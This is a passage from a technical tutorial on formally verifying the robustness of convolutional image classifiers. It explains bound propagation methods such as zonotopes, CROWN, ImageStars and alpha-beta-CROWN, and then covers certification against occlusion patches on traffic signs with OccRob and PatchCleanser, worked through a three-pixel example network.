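h1 and h2 can't both reach 0.2, because h1 reaches it only if the middle pixel, x2, is 0.4, and h2 only if x2 is 0.6. Intervals miss this because they don't capture that both values depend on x2. The same loss of precision occurs at every layer of a deep network, so the ranges usually become far too wide to prove anything unless engineers trained the network with interval bounds in mind.

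### Zonotopes

A zonotope records what different values have in common. It writes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. A noise term that appears in two values has to be the same in both. The pixels of the example are x1 = 0.5 + 0.1e1, x2 = 0.5 + 0.1e2 and x3 = 0.5 + 0.1e3. Affine layers only add and scale these expressions, so they lose nothing:

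z1 = 0.1e1 − 0.1e2

z2 = 0.1e2 − 0.1e3

An unstable ReLU doesn't fit this form, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If the input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line connects the ReLU's outputs at the two ends of the range:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The ReLU never rises above this line. The lower line of the zonotope has the same slope and passes through the origin. The output is the line halfway between the two, plus a new noise term that covers the distance to either side. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the lines are 0.5z + 0.1 and 0.5z, which gives

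h1 = 0.5z1 + 0.05 + 0.05e4

h2 = 0.5z2 + 0.05 + 0.05e5

In the sum h1 + h2, the noise term e2 of the middle pixel cancels, leaving 0.1 + 0.05(e1 − e3 + e4 + e5). This is at most 0.3, so the margin is at least −0.05. That bound is tighter than the interval bound, but it is still not a proof. The zonotope keeps the shared dependence on x2, but it treats the errors of the two ReLUs, e4 and e5, as independent of each other and of the pixels.

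AI2, a verifier published by Gehr and colleagues in 2018, used zonotopes with a looser ReLU rule. DeepZ, from the same year, uses the two parallel lines and performs much better, according to Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The drawback of zonotopes is that they have many noise terms. A 32×32 colour image starts with 3,072 if every value may change, and every unstable ReLU adds another. Storing a layer of 16,384 neurons in full would take about 50 million coefficients for the input terms alone, compared with 32,768 numbers for intervals. Graphics processors make this more manageable, and Kaulen and colleagues report that two tools in the 2025 competition, CORA and PyRAT, rely on zonotopes.

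### Linear upper and lower bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN, two verifiers that use almost the same method, keep the upper line around a ReLU but let the lower line be h ≥ αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, so the two lines don't have to be parallel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, sets the slope separately for each neuron. A natural choice is the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area is (1 − α)u²/2 + αl²/2, so α should be 1 if the range extends further above zero than below it, and 0 if it extends further below.

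The verifier also works backward. It starts with the formula for the margin and replaces each layer's outputs with bounds in terms of its inputs, until only pixels remain. In the example:

1. The margin is 0.25 − h1 − h2. Both hidden values reduce the margin, so its worst case needs their upper lines.
2. Inserting 0.5z + 0.1 for each gives a margin of at least 0.05 − 0.5z1 − 0.5z2.
3. Inserting the convolution gives 0.05 − 0.5x1 + 0.5x3. The middle pixel has cancelled.
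4. In the pixel box, this is smallest at x1 = 0.6 and x3 = 0.4, where it equals −0.05.

The last step is easy for any network. If the final bound is a·x + c, its minimum over the pixel box around x₀ is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a.

The result equals the zonotope's because this margin needs only the upper lines, which the two methods share. At the worst point, where x2 = 0.5, both ReLUs have an input and true output of 0.1, but the upper lines allow 0.15 each. The bound loses the exact relation between each ReLU's input and output. In networks where some hidden values raise the margin, being free to choose the lower line helps, and Salman and colleagues note that CROWN and DeepPoly give better results than DeepZ.

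The upper line depends on l and u, so the verifier needs the input range of every unstable ReLU before it can bound the margin. It computes these ranges the same way, by working backward from each neuron to the pixels. Later layers need longer backward passes, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Convolution and pooling in the backward pass

Going backward through an affine layer means multiplying the current coefficients by the layer's weight matrix. For a convolution, the verifier doesn't have to write out this matrix, most of which is zeros. In step 3 above, the coefficients of z1 and z2 are both −0.5. The verifier places a copy of the filter (1, −1) at each position, multiplies it by the coefficient there, and adds up the overlapping copies:

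−0.5 · (1, −1, 0) − 0.5 · (0, 1, −1) = (−0.5, 0, 0.5)

This operation is a *transposed convolution*. It takes the coefficients of a layer's outputs and returns those of its inputs, using only the filter. Training software already uses it to compute gradients, so fast implementations for graphics processors exist.

The sparsity also helps when the verifier bounds a single hidden neuron. With 3×3 filters, a neuron in the first layer depends on a 3×3 patch of pixels, one in the second layer on 5×5 and one in the third on 7×7, so a backward pass from an early neuron involves few coefficients. But each neuron needs one pass for its lower limit and another for its upper limit, so a layer with 16,384 neurons needs up to 32,768 passes. The verifier can skip neurons that faster bounds already show to be stable.

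Max pooling makes the enclosure looser again. Its output is at least as large as each of its inputs, so any input can serve as a lower bound. The simplest upper bound is a constant, the largest value that any input can reach. Suppose a pooling window has two inputs, a1 between 0 and 4 and a2 between 0 and 2. The constant bound is 4 for every image, even one in which a1 is 0 and the output can't exceed 2.

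*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) proposes tighter upper bounds that depend on the inputs. For this window, the bound is 2 + 0.5·a1, which is correct at both ends of a1's range. In a small demonstration network, these bounds lowered the upper limit on the output from 7 to 6.5. If the bounds are too loose and the verifier has to split the problem into cases, a 2×2 pooling window can need four, one for each input that might be the largest, while a ReLU needs two.

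### ImageStars

Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, designed an enclosure for images. An ImageStar consists of an anchor image c, several generator images v₁ to vₘ, and a list of linear constraints on the coefficients α₁ to αₘ. It contains every image of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. (These α are unrelated to the slopes in CROWN.) A zonotope is the special case in which each coefficient has its own fixed range and there are no other constraints.

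A convolution maps an ImageStar exactly to another ImageStar. The verifier applies the filters to the anchor and to each generator, adds the layer's constants to the anchor only, and leaves the constraints unchanged. In the three-pixel example, the anchor (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0), and the generator that changes only the middle pixel becomes (−1, 1), because a brighter middle pixel lowers z1 and raises z2. The verifier handles average pooling and fully connected layers the same way.

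ReLUs can be handled exactly or approximately. The exact mode splits the ImageStar in two at every unstable ReLU and processes both parts, so the number of sets can double each time. The approximate mode adds a coefficient for the ReLU's output h and three constraints: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These form a triangle, which is smaller than the zonotope's band and, unlike the band, excludes negative outputs. Max pooling also has an exact mode, which splits the ImageStar, and an approximate mode, which adds a coefficient.

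Finding l and u is the slow part, because computing the exact range of each value requires solving linear programs. For a set of 224×224 images with 32 channels, Tran and colleagues estimate that this would take about ten hours if each program took a hundredth of a second. They use quick estimates to rule out most of the stable neurons and solve linear programs only for the remaining neurons.

| Enclosure of the three-pixel example | Largest h1 + h2 | Smallest margin at ε = 0.1 | Proves robustness for ε below |
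|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.4 | −0.15 | 0.0625 |
| Zonotopes | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.083 |
| Linear bounds | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.083 |
| ImageStars, approximate | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.083 |
| Both ReLUs split | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

Tran and colleagues compared the approximate mode of ImageStars with the methods of DeepZ and DeepPoly on three convolutional networks for handwritten digits. They selected the brightest pixels of each image, 15 to 25 on average, and let each vary between black and a very dark grey. In the hardest setting, ImageStars proved robustness for 71 of 100 images on the small network and 88 on the medium one, while DeepPoly's method proved it for 65 and 38. DeepZ's zonotopes proved none. Tran and colleagues wrote their own versions of both rival methods, so the running times and memory failures they report may reflect those versions more than the original tools.

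Tran and colleagues also tested VGG16 and VGG19, two large photograph classifiers, but only on extremely small input sets. Each set was a segment of the straight line from a photograph of a bell pepper to an adversarial version of it, and covered one or two ten-millionths of the line's length. For a segment 98% of the way along the line, the approximate mode returned "unknown" for VGG19, while the exact mode found a real counterexample, an image that the network classified as a strawberry. They conclude that all methods, including theirs, can handle large networks only when the input set is small. Two tools in the 2025 competition, NNV and nnenum, use ImageStars.

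### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains all the input and output pairs of a ReLU on [l, u]. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) So a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately, using only its input and output, can't get a tighter bound than by using the triangle at every unstable ReLU. Salman and colleagues call the best bound obtainable this way the *convex relaxation barrier*. They show that it applies to a family of verifiers that includes DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, and to others that solve the dual problem. In the three-pixel network with ε = 0.1, the barrier is −0.05, which the linear bounds above already reach.

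To measure how much the barrier matters, Salman and colleagues computed the best triangle bounds exactly for several networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. One was a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, trained on adversarial examples and tested with ε = 0.1. The best triangle bounds left 61.6% of the test images unproved, compared with 71.3% for a fast method of the same family. A mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit left 34.4% unproved, so at least 27% of the images were robust, but no verifier in the family could prove it. For a network trained to be easy to verify, the best triangle bounds left 17.2% unproved, compared with an exact figure of 14.5%. The barrier is therefore a serious problem mainly for networks trained without taking the verifier into account.

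There are several ways past it. A verifier can still relax one neuron at a time if it uses the inputs of the preceding affine layer as well as the single number z. In the example, h1 is either 0 or x1 − x2, and neither can exceed 0.6 − x2. Likewise, h2 can't exceed x2 − 0.4. Adding the two gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (0.6 − x2) + (x2 − 0.4) = 0.2

This proves a margin of 0.05 without splitting. The triangle can't express either inequality, because it contains only the difference between the pixels, not x2 itself. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this kind of relaxation and a fast method for computing bounds with it. In the paper's experiments, these bounds are tighter than the best possible triangle bounds.

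Other verifiers relax several neurons together. PRIMA, for instance, adds constraints that link groups of ReLUs in a layer. Semidefinite programming can also account for interactions within a layer, but it is very slow. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared these two approaches with linear bounds and with branch and bound. One of their tests used 200 images and ε = 0.3 on a convolutional network for handwritten digits that had been trained on adversarial examples.

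| Method | Verified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds (CROWN, DeepPoly) | 1.0% | 0.1 seconds |
| Semidefinite programming | 43.4% | more than 20 hours |
| PRIMA | 44.5% | 136 seconds |
| Branch and bound (β-CROWN) | 70.5% | 21 seconds |

An attack found counterexamples for enough images that no method could have exceeded 76.5% verified accuracy. Branch and bound raised verified accuracy by 4.5 to 25 percentage points over plain linear bounds on six networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

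### How α,β-CROWN closes the gap

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and adds several techniques to tighten the bounds. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines. CROWN picks each slope by a fixed rule, but the best choice depends on the rest of the network. If a later neuron computes h1 alone, α = 0 gives the exact lower bound of 0. If it computes h1 − z1, α = 0 gives a lower bound of −0.2, while α = 1 gives the exact value of 0. The verifier therefore optimizes the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimizing at any time without losing soundness.

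The β handles the splits. Splitting a ReLU by the sign of its input z also restricts the possible images. Plain linear bounds don't use this restriction. For example, suppose that the three-pixel network had a third filter, z3 = x1 − x3, and that the verifier were examining the case z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0. Brightness then never falls from left to right, so z3 can't be positive. Plain linear bounds still give z3 ≤ 0.2. β-CROWN subtracts each split condition, multiplied by a number that is zero or more:

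z3 ≤ z3 − β1·z1 − β2·z2

This is true because z1 and z2 are at most zero in this case. In terms of the pixels, the right-hand side is (1 − β1)x1 + (β1 − β2)x2 + (β2 − 1)x3. Its maximum is the old bound of 0.2 when both multipliers are 0, and 0 when both are 1. In the second case the third ReLU must be inactive, so the verifier doesn't have to split it. Any allowed values of the multipliers and slopes give a valid bound, so the verifier improves both by gradient ascent.

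Multipliers also make the method complete. Some combinations of splits are contradictory, so no image satisfies them all. Plain linear bounds can fail to reveal this, and the verifier could then split every ReLU and still have no answer. With multipliers, a contradiction makes the bound keep rising without limit. Wang and colleagues proved that, with the best slopes and multipliers, β-CROWN reaches the same bound as a linear-programming solver given the same ranges for the hidden neurons. It can reach a tighter bound by improving those ranges at the same time.

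On the original three-pixel network, the verifier ends up with the same three cases as Reluplex. Larger networks can need far more, but the calculations consist of matrix products and convolutions, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. On a set of CIFAR-10 queries, Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with an older verifier that used the same rule for choosing splits but computed bounds with a linear-programming solver. On one network, the older verifier examined about 1,000 cases per query in an average of 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36% of queries. β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases per query in an average of 226 seconds and ran out of time on 6%. A better rule for choosing splits reduced β-CROWN's average time to 118 seconds. The figures for the older verifier came from its own developers, so differences in hardware probably account for part of the difference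 in speed.

Cutting planes tighten the bounds before any split. A cutting plane, or cut, is an added inequality that every real image satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. In the example, h1 + h2 ≤ 0.2 is a cut because the triangles allow a sum of 0.3. This cut alone completes the proof, but in a large network each cut removes only some of the points that no real image produces. Mixed-integer solvers are good at finding cuts, but on large networks they are slow at almost everything else.

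Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, therefore divide the work between two processors. A mixed-integer solver, with its own splitting switched off, searches for cuts on the CPU while the GPU runs branch and bound, using additional multipliers to include the cuts in its linear bounds. The cuts may link neurons in any layers and may include the 0-or-1 variables that indicate whether a ReLU is active. With these cuts, their verifier was the first to solve every query in the oval20 benchmark, taking less than five seconds on average.

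### Where the two approaches meet

α,β-CROWN now differs little from the satisfiability approach, since both split ReLUs into cases. A satisfiability-based verifier traditionally decides each case with exact linear constraints, while α,β-CROWN computes a bound and splits again if the bound is too loose. Once every unstable ReLU in a case has been split, no relaxation is left, and the bound can reach the exact value.

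The satisfiability solvers have moved in the other direction, and both Marabou and NeuralSAT use approximate bounds. Even NeuralSAT's learned clauses have a counterpart among the cuts. Let a17 be 1 if ReLU 17 is active and 0 if it isn't, and define a230 and a5 in the same way. The clause "17 inactive, or 230 inactive, or 5 active" is then the linear inequality

a17 + a230 − a5 ≤ 1

which has the form that Zhang and colleagues allow. For smaller networks, according to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also passes the complete mixed-integer problem to a solver, after tightening the ranges with its own bounds. In 2025 its developers added a procedure that discards parts of a case already ruled out and narrows the ranges in what remains.

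### Simplifying a convolutional network

All the methods so far enclose the values that pass through the network and leave the network unchanged. CNN-ABS, a framework by Ostrovsky and colleagues, uses abstraction to make the network smaller and works with an existing exact verifier. It uses the fact that each neuron in a convolutional or pooling layer depends on only part of the previous layer.

CNN-ABS first selects the deepest convolutional or max-pooling layer before the first fully connected layer. It bounds every neuron in this layer with a method like those above, disconnects the neurons from their inputs, and lets each take any value within its range. This lets it delete earlier neurons that no longer influence the output. The smaller network can produce every output the original can, and usually more. So if the exact verifier proves the smaller network robust, the original is robust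 too.

If the verifier finds a counterexample instead, CNN-ABS runs the original network on its pixels. If the label changes there too, the query is settled. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and CNN-ABS reconnects some of the neurons, restores any deleted ones they need, and tries again. In the worst case it ends up with the original network, so CNN-ABS is complete if the verifier is.

In the three-pixel network, CNN-ABS could disconnect h1 and h2 from the pixels. With ε = 0.06, each ranges from 0 to 0.12, so their sum is at most 0.24 and the first attempt succeeds. With ε = 0.1, the verifier sets both to 0.2, a combination no image can produce. Reconnecting only h1 doesn't help, because h2 can still be 0.2 whatever the middle pixel is. CNN-ABS has to reconnect both, and the earlier attempts only add to the running time.

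Ostrovsky and colleagues tested CNN-ABS with Marabou on three convolutional networks for handwritten digits, with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons each. They used 100 images, three values of ε (0.01, 0.02 and 0.03) and a one-hour time limit. Each query checked only whether the label could change to the class with the second-highest score, which is easier than ruling out all nine other classes. CNN-ABS solved 1.13 times as many queries as Marabou alone. On the queries that both solved, CNN-ABS reduced the average running time by 15.7% and the median by 24.6%.

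CNN-ABS's advantage over Marabou alone came from robust images. It proved robustness in 61 cases where Marabou alone ran out of time, mostly after few refinement steps and on a network much smaller than the original. When a counterexample existed, CNN-ABS often had to restore the entire network and was no faster. It performed similarly with five different rules for choosing which neurons to reconnect first, such as preferring those near the centre of the image, and with a random order.

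## Turning occlusion into a query

A pixel box suits sensor noise, which changes every pixel slightly. A sticker or a clump of snow changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. Occlusion needs its own perturbation set because enlarging the box to include such changes doesn't help, as the blackened-pixel example in the first section showed.

### The choices that define a patch

Guo and colleagues describe an occlusion by its shape, size, position and colour. In a *uniform occlusion*, all covered pixels have the same colour, as with a plain sticker. In a *multiform occlusion*, each covered pixel varies independently within a stated range, which can represent dirt, graffiti or a printed pattern. The position may be limited to whole pixels or vary continuously. Real stickers don't line up with the pixel grid, and the software rescales the crop before classifying it, so the edge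 of a patch usually falls partway across a pixel.

Some of these sets are small enough to check without a verifier. A 5×5 patch fits into a 32×32 image at 28 positions in each direction, or 784 in total. If the whole patch is one of 256 grey levels, there are 784 × 256 = 200,704 occluded images. A graphics processor can classify all of them within minutes, which amounts to a proof because the set contains no other images.

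| 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image | Number of occluded images | Can one run them all? |
|---|---|---|
| One grey level, whole-pixel positions | 200,704 | Yes |
| One RGB colour, whole-pixel positions | about 13 billion | In a day or two, at 100,000 images a second |
| 25 independent grey levels, whole-pixel positions | about 10^63 | No |
| One grey level, continuous positions | infinitely many | No |

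A multiform patch at a fixed whole-pixel position is a pixel box in which 25 pixels vary within a range and the others stay constant. Any verifier from the previous two sections can handle it, including those built for convolutional networks, though covering every position takes 784 queries. Each covered pixel may also keep its original value, so the set includes every smaller or irregular patch that fits inside the square and stays within the same range. Uniform patches lack this property, so a proof for grey 5×5 squares does not cover grey 3×3 squares.

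In the three-pixel network, a one-pixel patch over the middle lets x2 take any value from 0 to 1 while the other two pixels stay at 0.5. Then z1 = 0.5 − x2 and z2 = x2 − 0.5. At most one of these is positive, so

margin = 0.25 − |x2 − 0.5|.

A black or white pixel gives a margin of −0.25, and the label holds only for grey values between 0.25 and 0.75. If the patch may change the pixel by at most ε, the network is robust for every ε below 0.25, twice the limit for the full pixel box. The margin also depends on which pixel the patch covers. A black patch on the right pixel gives −0.25, but one on the left pixel leaves the margin at 0.25, because this network responds only to brightness that falls from left to right.

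### OccRob: the patch as extra layers

For continuous positions, OccRob attaches a small ReLU network to the front of the classifier to draw the patch. The patch is h rows high and w columns wide, with its top left corner at row a and column b.

1. For each row i, two ReLUs measure how far the row lies outside the patch: ReLU(a − i) for rows above it and ReLU(i + 1 − a − h) for rows below it. The columns get the same treatment.
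2. Subtracting both distances from 1 and applying another ReLU gives the row's coverage rᵢ, which is 1 for a fully covered row and 0 for a row clear of the patch. The column coverage cⱼ works the same way.
3. Each pixel's coverage is sᵢⱼ = ReLU(rᵢ + cⱼ − 1). It is 1 only if both the row and the column are fully covered.
4. The last layer mixes the original pixel with the patch colour μ: x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + sᵢⱼ(μ − xᵢⱼ).

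Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a 2×2 image whose top row is 0.4 and 0.6 and whose bottom row is 0.55 and 0.72. A black 1×1 patch at row 1, column 2 gives row coverages (1, 0) and column coverages (0, 1). Only the top right pixel is covered, so its value drops from 0.6 to 0. If the patch slides half a pixel down, to a = 1.5, both rows have a coverage of 0.5. Both pixels in the right-hand column are then half covered and become 0.3 and 0.36, while the left-hand column stays the same.

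A multiform patch needs an extra input for each colour channel of each covered pixel, giving the change to that value, between −ε and ε. Two more ReLUs per pixel carry these changes forward, one for increases and one for decreases, because a ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative. In the 2×2 example, a change of 0.1 turns the 0.6 into 0.7, and a change of −0.1 turns it into 0.5.

The last layer outputs an occluded image, which goes straight into the classifier. The occlusion layers and the classifier together form one larger ReLU network, whose inputs are the position, size and colour changes of the patch instead of the pixels. The original image is part of the weights. Marabou can therefore treat the query as ordinary local robustness. For a uniform patch, each query fixes the size, so only two inputs vary, a and b, instead of the 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image.

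The uniform colour μ is also part of the weights, so each query covers only one colour, and a proof for black patches doesn't apply to grey ones. If μ were an input, the last layer would have to multiply it by the coverage sᵢⱼ, which a ReLU network can't do exactly.

Suppose a black one-pixel patch slides continuously along the row of the three-pixel network from a = 1 to a = 3. Between the first two pixels, at a = 1 + t, the row becomes (0.5t, 0.5 − 0.5t, 0.5). Then z1 = t − 0.5 and z2 is never positive, so the margin is 0.25 − ReLU(t − 0.5). The label holds until a = 1.75 and is lost from there on. In this network, the margin at a position between two pixels is never lower than the margins at both neighbouring whole-pixel positions. This isn't true in general, because a patch between two pixels produces a blend of the images at those neighbouring positions, and a deep network may misclassify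 the blend even if it classifies both images correctly.

### Splitting the positions and sorting the labels

For a 32×32 image and a uniform patch, the added layers contain 1,216 ReLUs: 128 in the first layer, 64 in the second and 1,024 in the third. That is more than many of the classifiers Guo and colleagues tested contain. The number doesn't grow with the size of the classifier, but these ReLUs could still be too many for the solver to handle if most were unstable.

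OccRob therefore divides the positions into small rectangles and sends each to Marabou as a separate query. The image is robust if every query is unsatisfiable, so the division preserves soundness and completeness, and the queries can run in parallel. Small rectangles help because they leave few of the encoding's ReLUs unstable. Suppose a stays between 5 and 6 and the patch is five rows high. Then the patch cannot touch row 4, fully covers rows 6 to 9, and partly covers only rows 5 and 10, each by an amount that depends linearly on a. Every ReLU in the first two layers is stable. If b also stays between two neighbouring whole numbers, only the patch's four corner pixels have unstable ReLUs in the third layer, so the solver has to split only those and the classifier's own ReLUs.

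OccRob also poses a separate query for each wrong label, starting with the one that scores highest on the original image. That label is the most likely to overtake the correct one, and a single counterexample ends the search. On a sign classifier with multiform patches, Guo and colleagues found that this order made the search up to 5 times faster for non-robust images. Splitting the positions made it up to 8 times faster for robust images and up to 24 times faster for the others.

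### What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues tested six fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs, three for handwritten digits and three for traffic signs. They used the first 30 images of each dataset and allowed 60 seconds per query. The results for the 343-ReLU sign classifier cover 21 images, presumably because the network misclassified the other nine. The table shows how many of the 21 had a counterexample when each covered pixel could change by at most ε.

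| ε | Not robust, 2×2 patch | Not robust, 5×5 patch | Average time to prove an image robust, 5×5 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 9 | 124 seconds |
| 0.10 | 8 | 12 | 128 seconds |
| 0.20 | 10 | 16 | 127 seconds |
| 0.30 | 11 | 18 | 147 seconds |
| 0.40 | 14 | 19 | 169 seconds |

Even with ε = 0.05, barely visible changes to 25 pixels were enough to change the label of nine signs. Finding a counterexample took under 30 seconds on average. On the handwritten digits, a network with 600 ReLUs did better against small changes, but the number of images not robust to 5×5 patches rose from 5 to 22 out of 30 over the same range of ε.

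The counts of robust images are slightly less certain. For the largest digit network, with 2×2 patches and ε = 0.3, the results list all 30 images as robust although 0.15% of the queries timed out. At least in that case, an image could apparently be counted as robust without an answer to every query. For the sign classifier, at most 0.14% of queries timed out in any setting in the table, but the share reached 23% for the largest digit network with 5×5 patches and ε = 0.5.

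A second experiment used uniform patches and compared OccRob with a direct encoding, which writes the occlusion as either-or constraints on the pixels. With 5×5 patches on the same sign classifier, OccRob needed 28 seconds per image and the direct encoding 419. On the sign classifier with 1,300 ReLUs, the direct encoding timed out on 97% of queries and OccRob on 7%. On the 343-ReLU network, OccRob took 69 seconds per image for one-pixel patches but only 28 for 5×5 patches, probably because larger patches produce more counterexamples, which end the search early.

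For one fixed colour, this experiment has about a thousand whole-pixel positions, and running the network on all of them takes less than a second. The solver takes longer and adds only the positions between pixels. The multiform experiment has no such shortcut, so a solver is more useful there.

The sign classifiers are far from what a car would use. They distinguish 7 classes instead of 43, and their accuracy of 79% to 83% is well below that of the 2011 competition winners. None has a convolutional layer, though Guo and colleagues expect the occlusion layers to work in front of a convolutional network too. The annual verification competition includes tasks for a convolutional traffic-sign detector in its CCTSDB benchmark.

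### Where the encoded patch differs from a real one

In OccRob, a multiform occlusion can change each covered pixel by at most ε from its original value. With ε = 0.4, a white pixel can darken only to 0.6, so the patch looks more like a stain or a shadow than black tape. Modelling an opaque object of unknown colour requires ε = 1, with pixel values clipped at 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues report one test at ε = 1, using 2×2 patches on two networks that classify digits. It found counterexamples for 7 of 30 images on one network and 5 of 30 on the other. Their tests on traffic signs went no higher than ε = 0.4.

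The coverage formula is also only approximate at the corners of a patch. If a patch covers half of a pixel's height and half of its width, it covers a quarter of the pixel's area, but the formula gives a coverage of ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0. The true area is the product of the two coverages, and the formula underestimates it by up to 0.25. In the 2×2 example, a 1×1 patch centred between all four pixels, at a = b = 1.5, disappears, whereas a camera would record four slightly darker pixels.

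Placing multiform patches between whole-pixel positions adds a second approximation. A partly covered pixel should change by its coverage times the colour change, but Marabou can't handle such a product, so the tool uses ReLU(s + Δ − 1) for a coverage of s and an increase of Δ. This is exact when s is 0 or 1. But with a coverage of 0.5 and an increase of 0.4, the result is 0 instead of 0.2, and with ε = 0.4 no pixel changes until the patch covers more than 60% of it. A proof remains valid for all whole-pixel positions, but between them it covers weaker patches than Guo and colleagues' own definition. To be safe for a real camera, an encoding would have to overstate the effect of partial coverage. A simple way is to let every pixel the patch touches take any value between its original value and the patch colour.

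### How hard the problem is in theory

Guo and colleagues state that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete even for uniform patches. They argue that the problem is hard because an occlusion query is a special case of a general query known to be hard. But a special case can be easier than the general problem, so this doesn't prove the claim. The claim may well still be true, because a deep ReLU network can extract many true-or-false values from a single number, such as the position of a patch.

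For binarised networks, whose hidden neurons output only +1 or −1, the difficulty of verification depends on the type of colouring. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) shows that uniform occlusion can be decided in polynomial time when patches lie at whole-pixel positions and their colour can be any real number. For a fixed position, the input to each neuron in the first hidden layer has the form m·c + q, where c is the colour and m and q are constants. The neuron's output therefore changes at most once as c increases, at c = −q/m. A layer of N neurons has at most N such breakpoints, and the network's output stays the same between neighbouring ones, so it is enough to test a few colours per position.

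Goyal and Dutta work through a six-pixel image in which a patch of colour c covers four pixels. The two first-layer neurons receive 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, so the breakpoints are −1 and −1.5, and the procedure tests the colours −1.6, −1.5 and −1. This works because both inputs rise with c. If an input falls as c rises, the neuron still outputs +1 at the breakpoint and switches to −1 just above it, where the printed procedure may not test. This happens in a three-pixel network with the same ±1 outputs, where a patch over the middle pixel gives inputs of 0.5 − c and c − 0.5 and a single breakpoint at 0.5. The procedure tests 0.5 and 0.4 but no colour above 0.5, where the first neuron outputs −1. Testing one more colour inside each interval bounded by a breakpoint fixes this and keeps the running time polynomial.

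The result matters less for ordinary images, where a grey patch has only 256 possible values, but it explains why a single shared colour is so much easier to check than independent ones. When each covered pixel can vary separately, Goyal and Dutta prove the problem is NP-complete. They build a network that treats each pixel as true if it is brighter than 127.5 and false otherwise, then evaluates a logical formula on these values. The patch in their proof covers the entire image, so the theorem shows that no method is likely to be fast for patches of every size. It doesn't rule out a fast method for small patches on a large sign.

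### Bounding every position at once

Verification with interval bounds is faster but incomplete. For each patch position, the verifier lets the covered pixels range from black to white, keeps the others fixed, and propagates these ranges through the network. If the smallest margin these ranges allow is positive at every position, no patch of that size can change the label, whatever is printed on it. Chiang and colleagues proposed a certificate of this kind in 2020, extending a training method based on interval bounds.

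In the three-pixel network, a patch of unknown colour over the middle pixel lets h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 0.5. The interval bound on the margin is therefore −0.75, but the true minimum is −0.25. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that later research turned to smoothing and masking instead because of poor scalability.

Smoothing defences classify many small parts of the image separately and combine the answers by vote. A patch can touch only some of the parts, so it controls a limited number of votes, but small parts are hard to recognise. Zhou and colleagues list three smoothing defences tested with patches of 32×32 pixels on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, scaled here to 224×224 pixels. These defences classify 69% to 71% of clean images correctly and certify 38% to 41%. Masking defences keep clean accuracy above 80% on the same data.

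### Proof by masking

PatchCleanser, a masking defence from 2022, covers parts of the image with a fixed set of masks, chosen so that any patch of the assumed size lies entirely under at least one of them. For 5×5 patches on a 32×32 image, 36 masks of 9×9 pixels, spaced five pixels apart, are enough. The defence classifies the image once under each mask. If every mask gives the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every other mask in turn. If that mask's label stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns it. If no label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

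A clean image is certified if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, this takes 666 runs. These runs are enough to guarantee the correct label whatever the attacker's patch contains. Some mask, M, hides the patch completely, so the attacked image under M is identical to the clean image under M. The classifier therefore gives the correct label under M, with or without a second mask. If a different mask produces a wrong label, adding M as the second mask hides the patch and restores the correct label, so the wrong label is rejected.

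This argument treats the classifier as a black box, so it works for a network of any size or type, without relaxations or solvers. It reduces infinitely many possible patches to 666 runs of the classifier. But the guarantee applies to the classifier together with the masking procedure, which the car has to run on every sign. A verifier such as OccRob proves a property of the classifier alone. The masks are also sized for patches that align with the pixel grid. A sticker five pixels wide that starts partway through a pixel touches six, so it needs larger masks.

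The standard version of this defence certifies very few traffic sign images. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to two convolutional networks for all 43 GTSRB classes, a small one with five convolutional layers and a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters. Both classified at least 97.9% of clean images correctly, but the defence certified only 1.7% of images for the small network and 4.8% for the ResNet. Certification usually fails because some masks cover the centre of the sign. For the small network, a single mask near the border caused errors on about 3% of images, while any one of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed limit signs was certified, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when their digits are hidden.

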